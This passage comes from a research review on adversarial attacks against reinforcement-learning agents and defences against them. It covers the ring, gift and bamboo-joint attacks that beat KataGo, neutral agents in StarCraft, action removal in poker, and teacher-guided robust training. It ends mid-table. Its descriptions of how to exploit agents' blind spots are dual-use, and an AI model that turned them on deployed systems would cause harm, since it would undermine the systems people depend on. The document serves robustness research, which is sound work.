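The last two figures are each uncertain by 10 percentage points or more, so the drop between them could be chance. Even if the drop is real, ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

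### Weak against people, dangerous to programs

The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues put it on a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games in a month and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Its search still modeled its human opponents as KataGo, which probably put it at some disadvantage.

KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, novices beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This circle is good evidence that the adversary exploits a specific weakness. If Wang and colleagues had just found a faster way to train a strong player, that player would have beaten the novices too. Training the adversary to find this weakness took a lot of computing power, about 14% of what went into KataGo.

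Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of its new opponents' replies, and the best human players almost never beat these programs.

A person using the same strategy did much better. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a professional would almost never lose. At 100,000 visits, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero. Leela Zero has the weakness too, so the adversary's low win rate against it probably reflects the adversary's reliance on KataGo's habits.

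### Why self-play misses these positions

In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. Real training is finite, and it corrects errors only in positions that come up. A value network trained by self-play minimises roughly

$$\sum_s d(s)\,\text{error}(s)$$

where $d(s)$ is how often position $s$ occurs in games between copies of the agent. An exploiter looks for positions with a large error that it can reach, however small $d(s)$ is.

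Suppose a ring decides one self-play game in 100,000. Even if KataGo lost every such game, its win rate would fall by only 0.001 percentage points, too little to notice in a match against familiar opponents. But an adversary that can create a ring in nearly every game can use the same error to win almost every time, so even a very strong agent can be highly exploitable.

As an agent gets stronger, it can lose habits that protected it by accident. The final adversary did much worse against an early KataGo network than against the strongest one. Wang and colleagues examined games from partway through the adversary's training and suggest that the early network often made unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save its threatened stones. A stronger network would have little reason to make such moves against a copy of itself.

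Self-play can also produce fragile habits in cooperative games. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) studied agents that collect coins together. An ordinary adversary can ruin the game by refusing to collect any coins, which reveals nothing about its partner. The researchers therefore required the adversary to play in a way that would make sense with some other partner. One agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with this adversary, because it had learned to expect both players to always pass each other clockwise.

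Ding reports similar difficulties in the video game Street Fighter. Agents trained against varied opponents were mostly harder to exploit than one trained in single-player mode, but trained exploiters and human players still found weaknesses.

### A short search or a misjudged group?

KataGo may lose because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake with 1,600 visits. When they let it search longer, with 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight.

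But an adversary can adapt to a deeper search. After training against opponents that searched more, it set traps in which the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the decisive mistake, up from 6.4. In five positions from games it had lost with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion. The formula above suggests why. If the network rates nearly every continuation as safe, the value estimates don't direct the search toward the one that isn't.

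More search thus compensates for the error but doesn't remove its source, which seems to be how the network evaluates rings. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones, where only one position in each pair contained a complete ring. The change hardly affected the score and didn't change the best moves, but many KataGo networks evaluated the two positions in some pairs very differently. A few channels in the network's 26th layer also responded differently across the whole board. When the ring was already broken, moving a stone had no such effect.

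The adversary's results on smaller boards also suggest that it wins because of the ring. It won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points, the same sizes on which it built rings. Simple strategies such as playing along the edge or copying KataGo's moves in mirror image almost never beat the patched program, so unusual play alone wasn't enough to win.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that the network passes information around the ring but has no way to detect when that information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. The experiments fit this explanation but show only that the ring shape triggers the error, not how the network makes it. KataGo later trained on ring positions, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new ring attacks still beat it.

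### Harm from a third party

An adversary may not need to be the victim's opponent. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained "neutral" agents, which belong to neither side and affect the victims only through the shared environment. They tested these agents in the strategy game StarCraft II and in a driving simulator.

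| Task | Victims' success, no attack | Victims' success, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft: one soldier a side | 100% | 4% |
| StarCraft: eight soldiers a side | 95% | 8% |
| StarCraft: ten mixed units a side | 96% | 0% |
| Motorway driving | 100% | 12% |
| Junction | 72% | 28% |

A neutral agent can't simply take the victim's reward with the sign reversed, because it may not know that reward. Peng and colleagues instead reward it for outcomes that make the victim fail, such as damage or delay. It also sees only part of the environment, so a second network, $M$, estimates the reward at each step from the agent's observations $o_t$. Training fits the sum of these estimates to the final result:

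$$L = \Big(R_{\text{final}} - \sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2$$

The mere presence of extra units doesn't account for all the damage. In battles with eight soldiers a side, neutral agents trained with an older reward method lowered the victims' win rate by about 20 percentage points, while those trained with the new method lowered it by about 80. But on a harder StarCraft map, both methods lowered it by about 90 points, so almost any competent interference may be enough when the task is difficult.

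Retraining the victims on that harder map taught them to cope with the neutral agents and raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%. But it also lowered their win rate on the original task, without an attack, from 95% to 35%.

### Taking away the agent's options

*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies an adversary that removes legal actions before the agent chooses. For example, a poker player might be unable to raise at a critical moment, or a robot might lose the use of a motor. This adversary needs much more power than an opponent in Go, since it must control the platform or equipment the agent acts through.

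The damage from removing an action depends on how often the agent reaches that decision and how much it loses by taking another action. Kujur approximates the total loss as

$$\Delta V \approx \sum_h \rho(h)\,\big[Q(h,a^*) - Q(h,a_f)\big]$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the probability of reaching decision $h$, $a^*$ is the best action, and $a_f$ is the action that the agent must take instead. If a player reaches a decision in half of all hands and losing the best action costs 2 chips, the average loss is 1 chip a hand. The formula ignores the effect of one removal on later decisions.

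Kujur trained DQN agents on versions of Leduc poker, a small game used in research, and compared learned removals with random ones. The table shows the agents' average result per hand.

| Decision points | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 |

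The loss under learned removal was 2.2 times the loss under random removal in the smallest game and 4.8 times in the largest. Nearly all of the increase in this ratio came between the two smallest sizes, mainly because random removal became less harmful, though Kujur sees a trend towards greater vulnerability in larger games.

Removing actions does more harm when the decisions are well chosen. In a separate test on the smallest game, learned removal lowered the agent's score by 2.32 per hand, compared with 1.03 for random removal at the same number of decisions. In a chase on a small grid, always removing "up" did no harm because the agent found another route, but removing whichever action mattered most at each position lowered its average score from 0.70 to −0.58.

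Further training didn't help the agents recover. In the smallest game, a tabular Q-learning agent lost 0.58 per hand when the removals began only after training, but 2.65 when it continued training under them. The opponent was learning too, and probably became better at exploiting a player with fewer options. Some of the loss may also be unavoidable, because even a perfect player does worse without its best moves. KataGo, by contrast, still had a winning move until late in the game.

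## Can further training close the gaps that opponents find?

A developer who knows about an attack can add it to the agent's training. For the simulated runner in the previous section, this stopped one adversary but not the next. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the approach works better for Go programs. It tried three defences: adding ring positions to KataGo's self-play, training KataGo against a series of adversaries, and using a different type of neural network.

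Go should be one of the easier games in which to close these gaps, because an opponent can only make legal moves, the programs are far stronger than people, and a beginner can quickly learn to stop the ring attack. A perfect player would also be perfectly robust, so good ordinary play and good worst-case play don't conflict in principle. As in the original attack, the adversaries could query a copy of the victim's network but not read its weights.

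### Three measures of robustness

Tseng and colleagues define robustness in three ways. Under one, a program is *human-robust* if no opponent can make it commit a losing mistake that an ordinarily skilled person would avoid. The test involves a hypothetical observer who knows how the game will go and may hand some of the program's decisions to such a person. The program fails if the person would consistently and intentionally do much better. The word "intentionally" excludes habits that help only by luck, such as a beginner's needless captures, which disappear as the player improves.

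*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of the cheapest successful attack:

$$C_p(\pi) = \min_{\pi'} \big\{\, \text{compute to train } \pi' \;:\; \Pr[\pi' \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1-p \,\big\}$$

Let $C_p$ be the least compute needed to produce an attacker $\pi'$ that beats the victim $\pi$ with probability $p$, where $\pi'$ may use no more compute per move than $\pi$. When $p$ is 50%, $C_p$ is at most the compute used to train the victim, because repeating that training produces an equal opponent. Experiments can only set an upper limit on $C_p$, since an attack that needs less compute may exist.

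*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which the victim's results improve as it searches more. A natural baseline is how fast it improves against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. If it improves more slowly against an adversary, extra search is an inefficient way to fix the weakness that the adversary exploits.

### Adding positions by hand

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using hand-written ring positions to start a small share of its self-play games, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so its network learns how such fights turn out.

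After a year of this, the original adversary no longer won any games. Tseng and colleagues then resumed training that adversary against the December 2023 network, and its win rate rose as high as 92%. More search helped KataGo, but the retrained adversary still won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

A second adversary, which they trained from an early version that had not yet discovered rings, found something new. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 visits at which they consider this network superhuman. It relies on two features of Go. A player can't capture a group that has two separate enclosed spaces, called eyes. And a "superko" rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position. The attack goes as follows:

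1. The adversary leaves a group in KataGo's territory that is about to die because it has only one eye.
2. KataGo, for no benefit, plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones.
3. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but the superko rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its next move to make a second eye, which saves the group.

The project's page *Positional adversarial training* describes one such game. KataGo put its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. The same mistake at move 344 revived a large group, and another at move 366 turned the game against it. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks forbidden moves. The ring training probably didn't create this weakness, because KataGo's developer, David Wu, found that older networks misjudge the same positions.

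In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to the training. By May, the gift attack's win rate had fallen from 91% to 0% over 200 games, and the retuned ring attack's had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built larger rings. It beat the May network in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

The attack using larger rings also worked against the December network. At 65,536 visits it won 35% of games, compared with 27% for the adversary trained specifically against that network. The weakness therefore already existed in December, and the first search had missed it. Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned this attack too and beat the December network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

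### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence was meant to anticipate new attacks. Tseng and colleagues took the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues had attacked and trained it against a frozen adversary until the network's results stopped improving. They then resumed the adversary's training against the improved network, and repeated the process for nine rounds.

In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Each self-play game yields twice as much data, because KataGo learns from both sides' moves, so about 90% of the training data came from self-play. Trial runs had pointed to this figure, because the network often became weaker at ordinary Go with 80% or less self-play data and learned the defence more slowly with 95% or more.

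With 256 visits, each new version soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had trained on. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, probably because the training data still included games from every previous round, which Tseng and colleagues had not planned.

The last adversary still beat the last version of KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The last version was still superhuman, but the defence had made it weaker than the original network, which beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

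An outside attacker wouldn't have the intermediate versions to practise on, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh adversary against the final version alone. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. *Iterated adversarial training*, another of the project's pages, describes how this adversary gets KataGo to form "bamboo joints". A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. It is normally secure, because if the opponent plays on one point of the gap, the owner connects on the other. Here the joint is part of a ring that the adversary has almost surrounded. When the adversary threatens to split the joint, KataGo connects it as usual, which fills the ring's last liberty and loses the whole group.

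The drop to 4% shows that the defence made this attack much harder to carry out against a deep search. Another fresh adversary had a similar drop, from 91% to 5%. But neither result shows that the final version is safe at 4,096 visits, since the last adversary from the nine rounds won most of its games there. A stalled attack may also recover. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor) before it suddenly found a strategy that beat deep searches.

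### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other Go programs known to be vulnerable use, or probably use, convolutional networks. Each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so some rings might be too large for the network to track. A vision transformer divides the board into small patches, and each layer can combine information from all of them.

Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer entirely by self-play. They estimate that it reaches the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

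Convolution therefore isn't necessary for the weakness, though a much deeper transformer might do better. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where information has a shorter distance to travel. As it trained, it became both stronger at Go and more vulnerable to the original adversary. A convolutional network trained for comparison became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so transformers may have a slight advantage.

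A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better, but in an easier test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested one on 24 games from the original ring attack. What they call the attack probability was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. The games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, so the result doesn't show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it. The pure transformer also looked fairly safe until its attacker had time to adapt.

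### The cost of attack and defence

The table shows the training behind each attack in GPU-days. The attacker's total includes the training of the earlier adversary it started from, and the last column shows only the training added for the new attack.

| Attack | Victim's training | Attacker's total | Attacker's share | Added training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift attack, December 2023 network | 33,482 | 1,865 | 6% | about 1,700 |
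| Retuned rings, December 2023 network | 33,482 | 4,476 | 13% | 1,098 |
| Larger rings, May 2024 network | 41,511 | 3,671 | 9% | 293 |
| Last adversary, after nine rounds | 28,296 | 7,337 | 26% | 1,005 |
| Fresh adversary, after nine rounds | 28,296 | 1,401 | 5% | about 1,240 |
| Retuned rings, transformer | 563 | 2,632 | 467% | 409 |

The transformer is an exception because it had so little training. Even so, someone who already had the original adversary could adapt it with less compute than Tseng and colleagues had spent on the transformer.

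None of the defended programs is human-robust either. An amateur could almost always stop the ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring first, and could stop the gift attack by not offering the stones. On the third measure, extra search efficiently countered the gift attack and the fresh adversary's ring attacks, but not the strongest ring attacks.

Stopping a known attack, by contrast, takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, the defence took 282 GPU-days and the search for new attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, KataGo needed 8 GPU-days to learn its defence, and the adversary then needed 1,195 to get around it.

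The difference makes sense, because a defender with a working adversary can produce the troublesome positions in game after game. An attacker has to find a position that the victim misjudges, a way to reach it, and a way to keep the victim from noticing in time. But the defender has to remove every weakness, because an attacker needs only one. A defender who must also discover the attacks needs compute both to find them and to train against them, on average about 600 GPU-days a round. A hundred such rounds would take more compute than the entire training of the May 2024 network.

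The number of training rounds needed depends on how well the agent generalises from each one, and KataGo generalises poorly. All nine adversaries used rings, varying details such as the size of the group inside or the position on the board. A person who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo had to learn many of these defences separately.

David Wu gives a similar account in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He says that hand-made examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, but he considers the underlying research problem unsolved. Ring fights vary in the number of liberties, eye size and number of groups, in far more combinations than anyone could write down. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while a network seems to need examples of nearly every combination.

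Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest either more efficient ways to find varied attacks or training methods that generalise from fewer of them. They also mention defences that keep updating the program while an attacker is learning to beat it. In their experiments, they kept each victim frozen during the attack, which makes the attack easier.

### Populations and equilibrium methods

Several methods are designed to give an agent more varied opponents than self-play does, or to approach an equilibrium directly. Tseng and colleagues consider them promising but did not test them in Go.

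**League training** produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. The league contains main agents, which must do well against all players, and exploiters, which look for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. The league keeps frozen copies of past players, and the main agents practise most against those that beat them. Some exploiters regularly restart from an earlier network, which makes them less likely to keep refining one strategy. In the nine-round Go experiment, by contrast, each adversary started from the previous one, which may be why they all built rings.

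**Policy-space response oracles**, or PSRO, make the choice of opponents more systematic:

1. Play the policies in the population against each other and record the average results.
2. Compute an equilibrium of this smaller game, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among the policies.
3. Train a best response to an opponent that chooses its policy with those probabilities.
4. Add the response to the population and repeat.

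In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the population starts with a player who always chooses rock. The best response is to always choose paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between these two is to play only paper, and the best response to that is scissors. With all three in the population, the equilibrium is to choose each a third of the time, and no opponent can beat that strategy on average. An agent that trained only against its latest opponent would keep cycling from paper to scissors to rock.

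In finite two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this procedure is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium eventually if every best response is exact. In a game like Go, with colours assigned at random and no ties, neither side has an advantage, so a mixture of the population's policies is an equilibrium once no opponent can win more than half its games against it. The procedure must eventually reach that point because any response that wins more than half is new to the population, and the number of policies is finite.

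In Go, that number is far too large for the guarantee to help, and training finds only approximate best responses. The procedure may therefore stop because the search failed rather than because no weakness is left. Something similar happened during the nine rounds. The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were trained to beat, but the last adversary later beat all of those versions, even at 4,096 visits.

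**Counterfactual regret minimisation**, the method behind poker programs that have beaten professionals, has a more gradual guarantee. At each decision, it tracks how much better every other action would have done, called that action's regret, and chooses actions with high regret more often. In the basic form of the method, the exploitability of the average policy after $T$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the program updates every decision in the game separately, which is impossible in Go. A neural network that shares what it learns between positions can handle larger games, but the proof does not cover its errors.

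DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. In games like rock-paper-scissors, ordinary learning can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. DeepNash's training adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which makes learning converge. The resulting policy becomes the new reference, and repeating this process moves the agent towards an equilibrium. The convergence guarantee, like the others, applies only to an idealised version of the algorithm, without a neural network's approximation errors.

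Tseng and colleagues cite Grandmaster-level play in StarCraft, wins over professional poker players and the scale of Stratego as results for these methods. None of these results tested a finished, frozen agent against an attacker who used hundreds of GPU-days to look for its weaknesses, as the attack on KataGo did. AlphaStar's exploiters adapted to the main agents, but as part of training.

New adversaries still found weaknesses in the Street Fighter and pendulum agents described earlier, although both had trained against varied opponents. Results in smaller games are more encouraging. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* reports that agents trained against adversaries that must play sensibly kept high scores under two kinds of attack after training. Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence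 Modeling*, treat each step as a small game between agent and adversary and train the agent on that game's equilibrium values. Their agents had better worst-case returns in several games with an element of chance. However, attackers and defenders can both search much more of the possible play in small games.

### Newer Go networks

KataGo has changed considerably since these tests. The training project's update log lists a larger type of network from May 2024 and still stronger ones from March and April 2026. By August 2026 the developers had also released transformer networks. These misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. AI Sensei sells Go analysis, and its announcement doesn't mention adversaries. KataGo's log includes playing strength but no attacks by newly trained adversaries.

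In the summer of 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, credits part of the success to a long opening sequence that Shin had memorised, and thinks KataGo's settings made it play less aggressively than it should have in a handicap game. Shin's wins show that a person can prepare for KataGo's habits, but three games with a head start aren't enough to determine whether the newer networks still misjudge rings. Testing that would require training an adversary against those networks. The earlier results suggest starting with the existing ring adversaries, since one of them needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the May 2024 network.

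## How do expert policies make training more robust?

Adversarial training works only if the agent sometimes succeeds. An agent learns by comparing actions that led to more reward with actions that led to less, and it has nothing to compare if every episode earns zero. If a beginner wins one game in 1,000 against a strong opponent, a batch of 100 games has less than a 10% chance of containing a win.

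Schott and colleagues deal with this problem by weakening the attacks. The Go adversary avoided it by first playing an early version of KataGo. Another solution is to use an expert policy as a teacher, opponent or critic. An expert policy is a person or program that can already do the task reasonably well.

### Teaching a robust student

Training an image classifier against attacks is fairly easy, because the correct label stays the same when an attacker alters the image. A DQN has no such labels, and training it directly on altered screens can stop it from learning the game.

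Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by training two networks together, a method they call RS-DQN. The teacher is an ordinary DQN, and the student learns to choose the teacher's top action even when its own screen has been altered:

1. The student plays the game, and its transitions go into the replay buffer.
2. The teacher learns Q-values from a batch of these transitions in the usual way.
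3. A gradient attack alters each screen $s$ in the batch to make the student less likely to choose its current top action. The result is $\hat{s}$.
4. The student trains on the altered screens with the loss

$$L = H\big(S(\hat{s}),\; \arg\max_a Q(s,a)\big)$$

$S(\hat{s})$ is the student's set of action probabilities, and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is small when the student gives the teacher's action a high probability. The student becomes robust because it trains on altered screens paired with labels from unaltered ones, not just because it copies a teacher.

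The table shows average scores over 15 games, first without an attack and then under a four-step gradient attack that changed each pixel by up to about one brightness level.

| Game | DQN | RS-DQN student |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 → 0.0 | 29.3 → 27.9 |
| BankHeist | 222 → 3 | 113 → 121 |
| Pong | 20.2 → −20.7 | 16.7 → 15.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 → −2.8 | 93.3 → 70.3 |
| RoadRunner | 9,407 → 0 | 11,920 → 9,293 |

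The student kept at least three quarters of its score in every game, although its BankHeist score was only half the DQN's before the attack. Fischer and colleagues computed the attack from the student's own gradients, but the attack didn't account for later steps. A learned attacker would probably do more harm, as PA-AD did in the later BankHeist tests.

A second version of RS-DQN trains the student with interval bounds, which cover every possible alteration within the budget. On average, the student's choice provably stayed the same for changes of 1.1 to 2.0 brightness levels per pixel, depending on the game, compared with practically zero for the ordinary DQN. These are averages, so the student may have had less protection in some states. Scores fell only slightly in Freeway, but they fell from 20.2 to 5.1 in Pong and from 9,407 to 5,167 in RoadRunner.

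### Imitation before adversarial training

A teacher can also prepare an agent for adversarial training that would otherwise be too hard. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies an attacker who rearranges the environment before an episode begins. Wang and Liu used the cooking game Overcooked, in which one policy controls two cooks who make and serve onion soup. The attacker can make up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter.

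The attacker uses the policy's gradients to estimate which changes would most reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. In a kitchen called Matrix, such changes cut an agent's average score from 321 to 11. The extra objects mostly don't get in the cooks' way, but the agent has rarely seen them there.

An agent that scores close to zero in the altered kitchens can't learn much by practising in them. Wang and Liu's method, boosted adversarial training or BAT, therefore begins with supervised learning. The teacher is the agent's own original policy $\pi$, which is competent in the ordinary kitchen. They record 20 episodes of its play, add objects to copies of the recorded states, and train a new policy $\pi_s$ with two losses:

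$$L_o = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_s(\cdot|s)) + |V(s)-V_s(s)|\big]$$

$$L_p = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^T(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_s(\cdot|\hat{s})) + \max(|V(s)-V_s(\hat{s})| - 0.05\,|V(s)|,\,0)\big]$$

Here $\hat{s}$ is the recorded state $s$ with objects added, and $V$ and $V_s$ are the old and new value estimates. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The first loss preserves the agent's behaviour in the ordinary kitchen, and the second makes it behave similarly when objects are added.

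The second loss is looser because an extra object sometimes changes what the agent should do. For example, an onion on a nearby counter could save a cook a trip. The "temperature" $T = 1.5$ makes the teacher's preferences less extreme, so a 90% preference between two actions becomes 81%. The value estimates may also differ by up to 5% without penalty. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning for 8 million steps, starting from the ordinary kitchen, five kitchens chosen by the attack and five altered at random.

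The table compares BAT with additional ordinary training and with reinforcement learning that uses the same mix of kitchens but no teacher. Each cell shows the score without an attack, followed by the score under attack.

| Kitchen | Extra training | Varied kitchens, no teacher | BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 342 → 37 | 312 → 221 | 373 → 197 |
| Cross | 400 → 5 | 392 → 91 | 460 → 196 |
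| Double Rings | 325 → 39 | 304 → 154 | 373 → 138 |
| Double Counters | 305 → 9 | 331 → 88 | 353 → 99 |
| Matrix | 321 → 11 | 331 → 106 | 336 → 108 |
| Clear Div. | 550 → 5 | 540 → 114 | 612 → 248 |

Without an attack, BAT had the highest score in every kitchen. Under attack, its advantage over varied kitchens came entirely from Cross and Clear Div. In the other four kitchens, it averaged 135, compared with 142 without a teacher.

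None of the comparisons skips the supervised stage and applies adversarial training directly to the trained agent, so the experiment doesn't show how much the teacher contributed. Wang and Liu also don't make clear whether they recomputed the attack for each defended agent. If they reused old attacks, the agents' true worst-case scores could be lower than reported.

### Playing against an expert

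In a two-player game, an agent can learn from an expert on the other side of the board. Li, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Learn a Robust Policy in Adversarial Games*, argue that this should need less exploration than self-play, because the expert's moves lead to positions that other strong opponents are also likely to reach. But a beginner almost always loses to an expert, so they add a "ladder" opponent that improves gradually:

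1. The agent plays several games against the expert, and the algorithm records the expert's moves.
2. The ladder opponent trains to imitate those moves.
3. The agent plays several games against the ladder opponent, and both improve.
4. The cycle repeats.

The ladder opponent is weak at first because it has seen few expert moves, so the agent can win some games and learn from them. The underlying objective is

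$$\max_{\pi_a}\;\min_{\pi_\ell}\; u(\pi_a,\pi_\ell) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d_{\text{obs}}(\pi_\ell,\pi_o) < \delta$$

where $u$ is the agent's average result, and $\pi_a$, $\pi_\ell$ and $\pi_o$ are the policies of the agent, the ladder opponent and the expert. The distance $d_{\text{obs}}$ covers only positions in which the algorithm has seen the expert move. Elsewhere, the ladder opponent may play whatever is worst for the agent, which could prepare the agent for opponents other than the expert.

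Li and colleagues report no experimental results for this method. Practising against an expert also doesn't necessarily expose an agent to many adversarial situations. KataGo is far stronger than the adversary that beats it, but an agent that practised against KataGo would probably see few ring attacks.

### Using an expert's critic

Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, take guidance from an expert's value estimates rather than its actions. Their simulated drone flies to a destination past moving obstacles while an attacker falsifies its satellite position. The first expert is an agent that trained with an adversary contributing 10% of every action. Training then continues in stages:

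1. Freeze the expert's critic as a reference.
2. Alter the drone's observations with a gradient attack of size $\epsilon$.
3. Train a second critic so that its prediction errors have a similar distribution to the reference errors.
4. Use the second critic to update the drone's policy.
5. After a set number of episodes, make the second critic the new reference, raise $\epsilon$ by 0.25 and repeat.

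The prediction error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation for one step:

$$\delta = r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

The critic's loss is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of errors. The algorithm computes it by sorting both lists and averaging the differences between matching entries. If the reference errors are 0, 1 and 2 and the new ones are 5, 1 and 3, it compares 0 with 1, 1 with 3, and 2 with 5, which gives a distance of 2.

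This is meant to keep the value estimates from drifting as the attacks get stronger. But the distance doesn't depend on which state each error belongs to, so a critic could swap a large error in one state with a small error in another without changing it. Panda and colleagues use no ordinary critic loss during these stages to correct that.

In tests with a constant false offset in the drone's position, the adapted policy reached the destination within 500 steps in 99–100% of flights, compared with 20–24% for the best of the other robust methods. An agent with no robust training did better than those methods but much worse than the adapted policy. Against a different attacker, which made nearby obstacles seem farther away, the adapted policy's median flight took up to 22% fewer steps than that of the best other robust method.

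The first test measured success by whether the drone arrived in time, not whether it avoided collisions. Both attackers followed fixed rules and didn't adapt to the defended drone. In a separate test with eight obstacles, the original expert had more conflicts with them than any of three adapted versions, so the extra training helped. However, Panda and colleagues didn't run the same stages with an ordinary critic loss, which would have shown how much the expert critic added.

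### Staying close to an expert, then letting go

Another method lets the agent learn from reward but penalises it for acting differently from the expert:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_e)$$

$J(\pi)$ is the agent's expected return, $\pi_e$ is the expert policy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Similar penalties can keep an agent close to its earlier policy after it moves to a new setting.

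Suppose a delivery robot can choose among 100 routes while a saboteur blocks roads. One route earns 10 points, another earns 6 and the rest earn nothing. Before the robot knows anything about the rewards, it can pick a route at random, which earns 0.16 on average, or copy an imperfect expert. The expert takes the 6-point route 90% of the time, the 10-point route 1% of the time and routes that earn nothing 9% of the time, so copying it earns 5.5 on average.

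Once the robot has learned the rewards, the best policy under the penalty chooses each route with probability proportional to $\pi_e(a)\exp(r(a)/\beta)$. The penalty then holds it back:

| Weight $\beta$ | Takes the 6-point route | Takes the 10-point route | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 2% | 5.8 |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 6.3 |
| 1 | 62% | 38% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 97% | 9.9 |

Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, prove that a fixed weight always has this effect unless the expert is already optimal. At the best policy, a tiny change has almost no effect on the return, but a tiny change towards the expert does reduce the penalty. The penalised objective therefore favours a slightly worse policy. Their solution is to lower the weight as the learner improves:

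$$\beta = \eta\left(1 - \frac{\bar{R}}{R^*}\right)^k$$

$\bar{R}$ is the learner's recent average return, $R^*$ is the best possible return, $\eta$ sets the initial weight, and $k$ controls how quickly the weight falls.

The choice of $\eta$ and $k$ can affect whether training stalls. In the delivery example, suppose the robot finds the best policy for each weight before the weight changes again. With $\eta = 10$ and $k = 1$, the process gets stuck at a weight of about 4 and a return of about 6. The weight is too high for the robot to improve, and without improvement the weight doesn't fall. With $k = 2$, the weight falls faster and the return rises to 10.

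Fan and colleagues applied this rule to an attacker that tries to make simulated self-driving cars crash. The attacker can alter a car's observations at most four times per episode and earns a reward only if it causes a collision, so it rarely succeeds by chance. They trained an expert to imitate earlier successful attacks, then used it to guide new attackers. The cars used policies trained with PPO, SAC or TD3, another off-policy algorithm. The table shows the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision, averaged over five training runs.

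| Car's policy and task | No expert | Fixed penalty | Fixed limit on divergence | Decreasing penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
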